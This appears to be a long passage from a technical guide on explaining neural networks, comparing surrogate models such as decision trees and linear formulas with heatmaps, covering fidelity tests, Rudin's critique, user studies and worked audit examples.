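Kappa doesn't show which answers the surrogate gets wrong. Suppose a network rejects five of 100 loan applications, and a surrogate rejects three of those five plus one other. Agreement is 97 per cent and kappa is 0.65, but the surrogate misses two of the five rejections, and rejections are probably the cases the user wants to understand.

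For numerical scores, R² depends on how widely the scores vary. The one-question tree from the previous section, "head visible?", has an R² of 0.90 on photographs that show either a whole bird or no bird. On only the photographs with a bird, its errors are the same size, but its R² is zero because the score in those photographs varies only with the water, which the tree ignores.

### Familiar inputs

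Anyone who can query the network can estimate a surrogate's fidelity on familiar inputs by comparing the two on a fresh random sample. If a finished surrogate gives the same label as the network on all 300 inputs in a sample, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on less than 1 per cent of such inputs. A surrogate that disagreed on 1 per cent or more would pass with a probability of at most 0.99^300, or about 0.05. At Clarifai's price, the 300 queries cost $0.96.

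Computer scientists call guarantees of this kind PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies them to trees that imitate BERT-family language models, in a study of gender bias. It also gives a bound for trees that still disagree with some of their training examples. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample.

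### New inputs

The one-question tree has an R² of −0.29 across all eight combinations of the toy bird's parts, so it does worse than always predicting the mean. It fails when the body is visible without the head, a combination that was absent from its training photographs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures in transformers. They trained small two-layer models to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention, the step that gives each earlier bracket a weight, in three ways:

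- keep only the main directions in which the internal representations vary;
- replace each representation with the centre of its cluster, much as Hou and Zhou did to extract automata;
- give all the weight to the bracket with the highest score.

The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

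Putting all the weight on one bracket caused the opposite error. The simplified version matched the original well on new patterns of familiar depth, but it did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested sequences, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate. A simplified version can therefore pass one test on new inputs and fail another.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap between languages was large when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one part of the attention lowered agreement on these names to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages.

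This may be because a simplification keeps the features that vary most in familiar data and drops weaker ones that matter elsewhere. Fitting it to more varied data might help. The experiments are indirect evidence about trees and formulas, because each simplified model kept most of the original network. There is even less reason to expect a separately trained surrogate to match the network beyond the surrogate's training data.

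### The same reasoning

Two models can agree on every available input but compute their outputs differently. For example, the toy classifier could calculate its eight scores with either max(H, B) or H + B − H·B. If half the head and half the body are visible on the lake, the first gives 0.60 and the second 0.75. If they had agreed there too, only their intermediate values could have distinguished them. In the power-grid study, the tree often chose the same action as the network but relied mainly on different inputs.

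Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore combine output tests with changes inside the network. They study three models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, that receive a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. For each model they look for a simple rule that turns its internal values into a prediction. A rule counts as faithful if it meets four criteria:

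1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its labels match the model's with a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule.

| Model | Rule | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Labelled rows vote, weighted by attention in layer 9 | 0.854 | 0.804 | Passes on 40 of 49 data sets |
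| TabICLv2 | Choose the class with the closest average representation | 0.864 | 0.854 | Passes on 43 of 49 data sets |
| Mitra | Labelled rows vote, weighted by attention in layer 9 | 0.860 | 0.815 | Misses the accuracy limit |

TabPFNv2's average accuracy gap also exceeds the 3-point limit, by more than Mitra's does. Since the rule passes on 40 data sets, its gaps on the others must average about 14 points or more. The rule's correlation with TabPFNv2 fell from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten, so users should repeat the test on the data set they are using. No simple rule worked for TabICLv2's numerical predictions.

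When Biloš and colleagues made the attention weights in TabPFNv2's layer 9 equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always predicting the most common class. The vote's weights are therefore necessary, although later layers may also contribute when there are many classes. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 have similar accuracy but reach their predictions differently. Exchanging their rules reduced accuracy about as much as equalizing the weights did. The class-average rule lost 33 points on TabPFNv2's representations, and the vote lost 40 on TabICLv2's.

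The rules also led to predictions about corrupted data. Flipping the labels of rows that are close to many others should skew a vote, and replacing values with their ranks should distort the distances to class averages. Flipping labels lowered TabPFNv2's score by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3, while using ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1. The score of an ordinary network trained on the same corrupted data fell much less. But each attack harmed both models about equally, so the results are better evidence that both rely on similarity between rows than that one votes and the other averages.

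Biloš and colleagues write that their rules are "not claims about internal computation". The caution is justified because the rules leave out how earlier layers produce the weights and representations. Still, the interventions give a stronger reason to trust the rules than matching outputs would.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because a readable surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it. The toy bird's six-leaf tree could do this, since it reproduces every score. A surrogate that agrees with the network in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the rest, and a user who can't tell which ones has reason to distrust all its explanations.

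A user who can run both the network and its surrogate can find the cases where their outputs differ. This doesn't help when the surrogate gives the same output as the network for a different reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history.

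Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. On tabular data with meaningful features, they are often about as accurate as complex models. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each piece has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error. Adding a surrogate to such a system gives people two models to check for faults.

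The argument is strongest for tabular data. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define for images, but expects that designers can build some forms of it into image networks without losing accuracy. A simple tree over pixels does lose accuracy. Frosst and Hinton's best soft tree made about four times as many errors on handwritten digits as their neural network.

### Replies to Rudin

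Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that surrogates can still help people understand a network, even though they are imperfect and work differently from it. Scientific models also contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, yet it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. On Fleisher's account, someone understands a system if they can use information about its causal patterns, which a surrogate may supply.

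Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem but asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law leaves out interactions that hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. But a Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms much farther, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. By Sullivan's standard, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Leading feature-importance methods often fail this standard, as would a surrogate that wrongly attributes COMPAS scores to race.

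Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law breaks down, but the conditions under which a surrogate fails are usually unknown. The experiments by Friedman and colleagues revealed failures that tests on familiar data had missed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore recommends validating post-hoc explanations systematically instead of giving them up. It points out that the same scepticism, taken to an extreme, would also rule out human experts' explanations.

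*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the opposing view that any match between an explanation and a black box's reasoning is due to chance. This is a fair warning about a surrogate tested only on outputs, but it is too strong if the surrogate has also predicted the effects of interventions.

Another reply is that an auditor often has to examine a network that already exists, as in the study of gender bias in BERT models, and building an interpretable replacement wouldn't reveal how that network behaves. The auditor can use a surrogate to form a hypothesis, such as that the network depends on gender, and then test it by querying the network with pairs of texts that differ only in gender.

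This reply is weaker if the provider supplies the explanation and has something to hide. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider can choose a favourable local explanation without being detected. In that case, it is usually better to test the decisions directly. An auditor who trains the surrogate independently partly avoids this problem, but still needs direct queries to confirm any findings from it.

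### When distillation into a tree is cheap

Rudin's advice and the auditor's task both raise the question of whether a small, accurate tree exists and how hard it is to find. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies this mathematically, with the error defined as

error = probability that the surrogate and the network give different labels

which is 1 minus the agreement. With queries alone, finding a small matching tree is NP-hard, or at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. White-box access makes it feasible under two conditions. The network must in effect compute a shallow tree, and a weighted sum of its activations must represent each partial path through that tree. For the toy bird, one such path is "head hidden and body visible". The sum has to equal 1 when this is true and 0 when it isn't.

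The algorithm builds the tree from these statements:

1. Test each single condition, such as "head visible", to see whether a weighted sum of the activations represents it.
2. Add one more condition to each statement that passes, and test again.
3. Combine the statements into the tree that agrees best with the network.

Discarding statements that fail keeps the search small. The running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs but, in general, exponentially with the tree's depth. Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees with 100 possible inputs, then tried to recover the trees from the networks. For trees of depth five, the most thorough search recovered four of the five correctly on all inputs, to within rounding, and the fifth on 97 per cent. It tested about 0.02 per cent of the possible statements. These networks were trained to imitate trees, so the experiment doesn't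 show how often an ordinary network computes one.

If a perfect match is possible, distillation needs few samples, about

log(1/δ) / ε

where ε is the error the user will accept and δ is the risk of exceeding it. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this gives 92, up to a constant factor, however large the network is. In practice, the user often wants the best small tree when none matches perfectly. This can take far more samples, and in some theoretical cases no finite number is enough.

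Some simple rules cannot be represented by a small decision tree. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) give the example of deciding whether two points in a road network are connected directly or through one intermediate point. To answer "no", a tree must establish for every intermediate point which of its two roads is missing. With 20 intermediate points, this takes at least 2^20 leaves, or more than a million. A surrogate that repeats one local rule at every point can express the same computation compactly. Le and Weber prove that distillation into this form is also efficient, but only for a fixed number of points, few repetitions and a shallow local rule. A tree may therefore fit poorly because it is the wrong form of surrogate, even if the network's rule is simple.

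### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

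In this framework, a researcher first chooses the questions that the surrogate should answer, the kinds of surrogate to allow, and a measure of error D. The aim is to minimise

L(e) = average of D(network's answer, answer of surrogate e)

over those questions. A question may concern an ordinary input or the effect of changing something inside the network. The paper distinguishes four ways to go wrong, all of which can occur with the toy bird:

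| Problem | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | With four LIME queries, the head's weight can be 0 or 0.60 | The range over repeated samples |
| Unsuitable form | The best linear formula has an R² of only 0.71 | The remaining error |
| Several equally good answers | The tree can ask about the head or the body first | All the answers that fit |
| Evidence for a different claim | High agreement serves as proof of the same reasoning | What the test measured |

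The two trees for the toy bird give identical outputs, so collecting more data can't show which question belongs at the top. Using a tree with fewer questions doesn't help either, because on photographs that show the whole bird or none of it, "head visible?" and "body visible?" fit equally well, although each is incomplete.

The paper also recommends repeating the analysis on networks with random weights, as in the checks for heatmaps. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. If trees fit the random networks as closely as they fit the trained one, high fidelity is no evidence that a tree captures something the network learned.

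A researcher can still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, and the framework only makes that choice visible. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses. When a surrogate will inform decisions, the effort of reporting these choices is small compared with the risk of trusting the wrong explanation.

### A short checking procedure

1. Write down whether the claim concerns familiar inputs, new inputs or the network's reasoning, and which inputs it covers.
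2. Compare the surrogate with the network on fresh inputs. For labels, report agreement, kappa and the errors for each class. For scores, report R² and the typical error.
3. Query inputs that the training data lacked, such as a bird with its head hidden, and report the results separately.
4. Train the surrogate again on several new samples. Rely only on features that all the well-fitting versions share.
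5. Repeat the procedure on copies of the network with random weights, if access allows.
6. Change the features that the surrogate marks as important, keep the rest fixed, and compare the network's response with the surrogate's prediction. A claim about internal reasoning also needs interventions inside the network.
7. Before using the surrogate to explain a single decision, check that both models give the same output for that case.

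## Choosing between a heatmap and a surrogate

Sometimes the question alone determines whether to use a heatmap or a surrogate. Schwalbe gives the example of checking whether a vision network has learned that eyes usually belong to something that can move. This is a relation between two concepts, which a heatmap of a single photograph cannot express. For other questions, either might help, and the choice depends on the user's knowledge and resources.

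The run counts in this table come from the tests and examples in earlier sections, so they show the scale and aren't fixed requirements.

| Method | Access | Domain knowledge | Knowledge of the surrogate's form | Network runs | Answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | Labels or scores | A suspected cause | None | 2 or more | Effect of one change | Misses causes nobody suspected |
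| Occlusion | Scores | Fill, patch size | None | 170 per map | Heatmap | Misses redundant parts |
| Prediction difference analysis | Scores | What could plausibly fill the gap | None | 462,250 per map | Heatmap | Underrates parts that are easy to guess |
| RISE | Scores | Fill, grid size | None | 4,000 to 8,000 per map | Heatmap | Differs between repeated runs |
| Shapley values | Scores | Fill, units to hide | Additive formula | 4,902 for 50 superpixels | Heatmap | Same map for "either" and "both" |
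| Optimised masks | Gradients | Fill, size of region | None | 300 to 9,600, each with a backward pass | Region | Shows one of several sufficient regions |
| LIME | Scores | Fill, units to hide | Linear formula, kernel width | 5,000 per input | Weights | Changes with kernel width |
| Anchors | Labels | Fill, units to hide | Precision and coverage | Depends on the search | If-then rule | Omits alternative rules |
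| Local tree | Scores | Fill, units to hide | Depth, thresholds | Similar to LIME | Branching rules | Can vary between samples |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | Units of text | Sparse linear formula | 32 to 256 per answer | Heatmap over sentences | Splits credit between duplicates |
| ProxySPEX | Scores | Units to hide | Interaction terms | About 2,000 for 100 units | About 200 terms | Hard to read |
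| Global tree | Labels or scores | Features, typical inputs | Depth, splitting rule | Thousands, once | Branching rules | Structure varies with the sample |
| Additive curves | Scores | Features, typical inputs | Smoothness, pairs of features | Thousands, once | One curve per feature | Averages out interactions |
| Model-based tree | Scores | Features, typical inputs | Splits and formulas | Thousands, once | A formula for each group | Many leaves for gradual effects |
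| Automaton | Hidden states | Typical sequences | Number of states | One per sequence | States and arrows | No arrow for unseen words |

### Expertise

Ras and colleagues write that distillation offers many more forms of explanation than heatmaps, but requires specialised knowledge of both the application and the readable model. Heatmaps also require knowledge of the application, starting with the choice of what to fill a region with. For tissue slides, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or shifting its colours to imitate a different stain. Someone who has never studied such slides can't judge whether the result still looks like tissue. Choosing the patch size takes similar knowledge, because the patch should fit the evidence, which may be a single dividing cell or a whole gland.

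Whoever builds a surrogate also has to choose its form, the features it may use, the concepts that will stand in for pixels, and the examples to run through the network. These choices require some statistics as well as knowledge of the subject.

A surrogate is safer for a beginner in one respect. If a linear formula is unsuitable, its R² on new inputs will usually be low, which is easy to see, whereas a heatmap made with an unsuitable fill looks as convincing as one made with a good fill.

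### Computing cost

Suppose a user labels 50,000 inputs with the network to train a global surrogate. The same number of queries would produce about 296 occlusion maps of 169 runs each, or six RISE maps with 8,000 masks each. At Clarifai's price, either choice costs $160. Training the surrogate takes extra time, but the user can try several sizes and forms on the same recorded outputs. If the provider updates the network, the user needs to record all the outputs again.

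When users run the network on their own hardware, the queries may take too little time to matter. Computing 296 occlusion maps takes about two minutes at the speed Samek and colleagues measured for VGG-16. Labelling concepts in thousands of photographs would take people far longer. In pathology, however, Innani and colleagues report that RISE and some gradient-based methods often take hours per slide.

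### Are rules more objective than heatmaps?

Ras and colleagues describe heatmaps as potentially subjective and the rules of a decision tree as objective. Two people may see different things in the same red patch, whereas a rule such as "if the head and body are both hidden, predict 0.20" has one meaning. Ras and colleagues add that other software can process the rules directly, which is an advantage.

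The person who makes a surrogate tree chooses its inputs and size, and chance affects which rules it contains. *Approximation Trees* (2018) describes distilling the same random forest into a six-layer tree 100 times. When the algorithm drew its artificial examples only once, at the start, almost every tree had a different structure. Drawing more examples for uncertain splits reduced the variety to a few common structures.

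Even a stable procedure rarely reproduces a large tree exactly. A six-layer tree has 31 splits, so if each independently has a 95 per cent chance of coming out the same, the whole tree has a 0.95^31, or about 20 per cent, chance of doing so. This standard is strict, since two trees count as different if a single threshold differs, even if they make nearly the same predictions. Still, an occlusion map with a plain fill is more reproducible, though the tree is less open to interpretation.

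### Reusing a local surrogate

Ras and colleagues also suggest that one LIME model is enough for each set of similar inputs, provided the data don't change drastically. In the bird example, a fit with a very narrow kernel around the full picture approaches 0.70 + 0.20·W. This formula is right for all six combinations that show at least part of the bird and 0.60 too high for the two that show none. Because the formula doesn't include the head or body, a user can't tell from it that it fails when both are hidden.

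Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, tested how far local surrogates can be reused on 12 data sets, most of them tables of measurements. They typically made 500 local surrogates and then selected a few, using measures such as

coverage = share of inputs for which at least one selected surrogate has an error of at most ε

where ε is the largest acceptable error. The selection adds one surrogate at a time, always the one that improves the result most. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage for that number of surrogates. On many of the data sets, five surrogates matched the network about as well as all 500 did, including on new inputs.

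That supports reuse, but a new input has no label indicating which surrogate to use. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the surrogate assigned to the most similar training example, and acknowledge that this has obvious limitations. It would probably work badly for photographs, since two pictures can have similar pixels but different contents. They also found that several surrogates often fit the same input almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't single out one explanation.

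On an income data set, a single global linear formula matched the network better on new inputs than the full set of local surrogates did. A global formula is therefore worth trying first, especially since 500 LIME explanations with 5,000 samples each would take 2.5 million queries. Checking a reused local surrogate takes one query per new input.

### Which explanations help people predict a network?

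An explanation that helps people understand a network should also help them predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in an early controlled experiment with 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a separate test, they predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of an input. The cases included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so knowing the true answer did not help.

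LIME raised students' accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent. Anchors raised it by 5.01 points, which was not statistically significant, and neither method added as much as two points on film reviews. Prototypes, which explain a case by showing a similar one, added 9.53 points in the test with edited inputs. The LIME result on tabular data and this prototype result were the only significant ones among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

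Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heatmap with 1,150 participants, who saw the maps only while learning. These are the shares of the network's outputs that participants predicted correctly after three rounds of learning:

| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
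| Map made without the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

A heatmap can clearly show that a classifier relies on the background, as the husky classifier did. None of the six methods gave a clear benefit on the ImageNet task, which included many of the network's mistakes. A method's score on faithfulness tests did not predict how much it helped people. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found a limited benefit. Participants who saw heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation predicted 60.7 per cent of a network's outputs and less than half of its mistakes.

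In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of a heatmap. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap marked either the correct stretch or one shifted to the side. Participants predicted 69 per cent of the classes correctly when the heatmap was fully correct, 62.5 per cent when it overlapped the correct stretch by 85 per cent, and 54.4 per cent when it overlapped by 70 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The largest of these shifts was only nine points on a curve of 200 points, so a slightly misplaced heatmap can be almost useless.

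Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern that the AI used. Some of the others predicted well but described the wrong pattern. As in the lake example, the maps showed people where to look but not which property of that area mattered.

Surrogates aren't self-explanatory either. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a decision tree, a list of linear weights or a mixture of both, after excluding another 300 who failed a short comprehension test. The surrogates imitated a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features, and matched its predictions on 90 per cent of the cases shown.

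For mushrooms, people predicted 78.7 per cent of the network's outputs while looking at the tree and 65.6 per cent while looking at the weights. The mushroom data had less linear relationships than the wine data, and its tree was slightly smaller. For wine, once the explanation was out of sight, people who had learned from the weights predicted 72.3 per cent of outputs, against 63.9 per cent for those who had learned from the tree. They also succeeded more often at changing one feature to alter the network's output, at 43.6 per cent against 26.8 per cent. A tree therefore seems more useful when people can keep it open, while weights are easier to remember.

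Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Participants saw either no explanation, importance scores, a single changed house that would alter the prediction, or ranges of such changes. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, and it also relied on the AI more often. The differences between the explanation types were not significant, although Röber and colleagues call the ranges superior. No explanation type made people better at predicting the AI's output.

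None of these experiments gave one group a heatmap of a photograph and another group a tree for the same network, so we can't use them to rank the two families. They show that asking users which explanation they like is a poor way to choose. A team that plans to use explanations regularly can run its own small test, in which colleagues study 20 explained cases and then predict the network's output for 20 new ones.

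### A decision procedure

1. Write down the decision that depends on the explanation. If no possible result would change it, make neither a heatmap nor a surrogate.
2. If you already suspect a cause, change it in the input and query the network. When this answers the question, stop.
3. To find out where the evidence lies in one input, make a heatmap. Begin with occlusion, then repeat it with a different fill. If parts may be redundant, hide them in combinations too.
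4. To find out how parts of one input combine, fit a local tree or a formula with interaction terms.
5. To find out how the network treats many inputs, train a global surrogate if the features have names. If they don't, first decide whether naming concepts is worth the work.
6. Use the result to predict the network's output for an input that nobody has tried, and check the prediction.

For images, the segment tables in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* fall between a heatmap and a surrogate. They work with any classifier that a heatmap can be made for, but a person or a program must still outline and name the segments, such as the eyes of chihuahuas. The 50,000 queries in the earlier calculation would cover nearly 300 photographs. The tables show which segments usually matter but give no rule for how they combine.

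### A suspicious medical image

Suppose a model labels a tissue slide "malignant", but the pathologist sees no tumour and notices a pen mark near the edge. The quickest way to test whether the mark affected the score is to fill it with neighbouring tissue and run the model again. Filling a region of the same shape elsewhere on the slide shows how much the editing itself changes the score. Including the original slide, this takes three runs.

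If the pen mark makes no difference, the pathologist doesn't know what to suspect, so a heatmap is the better choice. The hospital can only query the model, so it needs a perturbation method with realistic fills. To save runs, it can first cover 100 large patches, one at a time and in some groups, and then divide only the ones that affect the output.

A global surrogate would not be worth the effort here. It would need many slides with labelled concepts such as gland shape or dead tissue, and Innani and colleagues note that experts often disagree about such labels. A surrogate would make more sense if the same unexplained error appeared on many slides.

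A heatmap also does not replace a test of the model's accuracy. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the cancer society ESMO, that considered performance and generalisability essential for AI tests of this kind but only recommended explainability.

### A risk model under audit

A global surrogate suits an auditor who wants to know how a bank's neural network rates loan applicants, because the features already have names and the question concerns all applicants. The auditor can fit the surrogate to the network's scores for a large sample of real applications, which avoids impossible combinations of features. Additive curves are a good starting point because they make it easy to see whether, for example, a higher income ever raises the predicted risk.

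If the curves fit poorly, splits that recur in several small trees may reveal groups that the network treats differently. Based on the results for wine and mushrooms, one can show others weights or curves when the relationships are mostly linear, and otherwise a tree that stays in view.

Some audit questions need no surrogate. To find out whether the network uses an applicant's sex directly, the auditor can switch that entry in 1,000 applications and compare the scores. This takes 2,000 queries, or $6.40 at Clarifai's price. The test won't detect indirect effects through correlated features, which the surrogate may help to find. To tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, the auditor also needs to query the network directly, making realistic changes to income or debt until the decision changes.

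### A language model's answer from documents

A user gives a language model 12 documents and receives a surprising answer. If one document looks unreliable, the user can delete it and compare the probability of the original answer before and after. If the user only wants to know whether the answer is true, reading the relevant document is better than any explanation of the model.

A heatmap over sentences is the natural choice when the user doesn't already suspect a particular cause, and ContextCite can make one from 32 altered prompts. The user should then delete the highest-ranked sentences together. If the answer remains probable, other sentences may also support it, or the model may be able to produce it without the documents. Deleting all 12 documents distinguishes these cases reasonably well.

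When several sentences seem to matter together, the user can look for the smallest set whose removal changes the answer. Ras and colleagues describe an early version for text classifiers, in which reinforcement learning searches for the fewest words to delete. ProxySPEX gives a fuller account of the combinations, but it needs about 2,000 runs for 100 sentences, which is hard to justify for one answer unless the stakes are high.

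A small tree or formula can't serve as a surrogate for a whole language model, because it can't reproduce free-text replies to arbitrary questions. If the user gives the model one narrow task, such as sorting complaints into five categories, the outputs become ordinary labels. A global surrogate is then possible if a short list of named features can describe the complaints.
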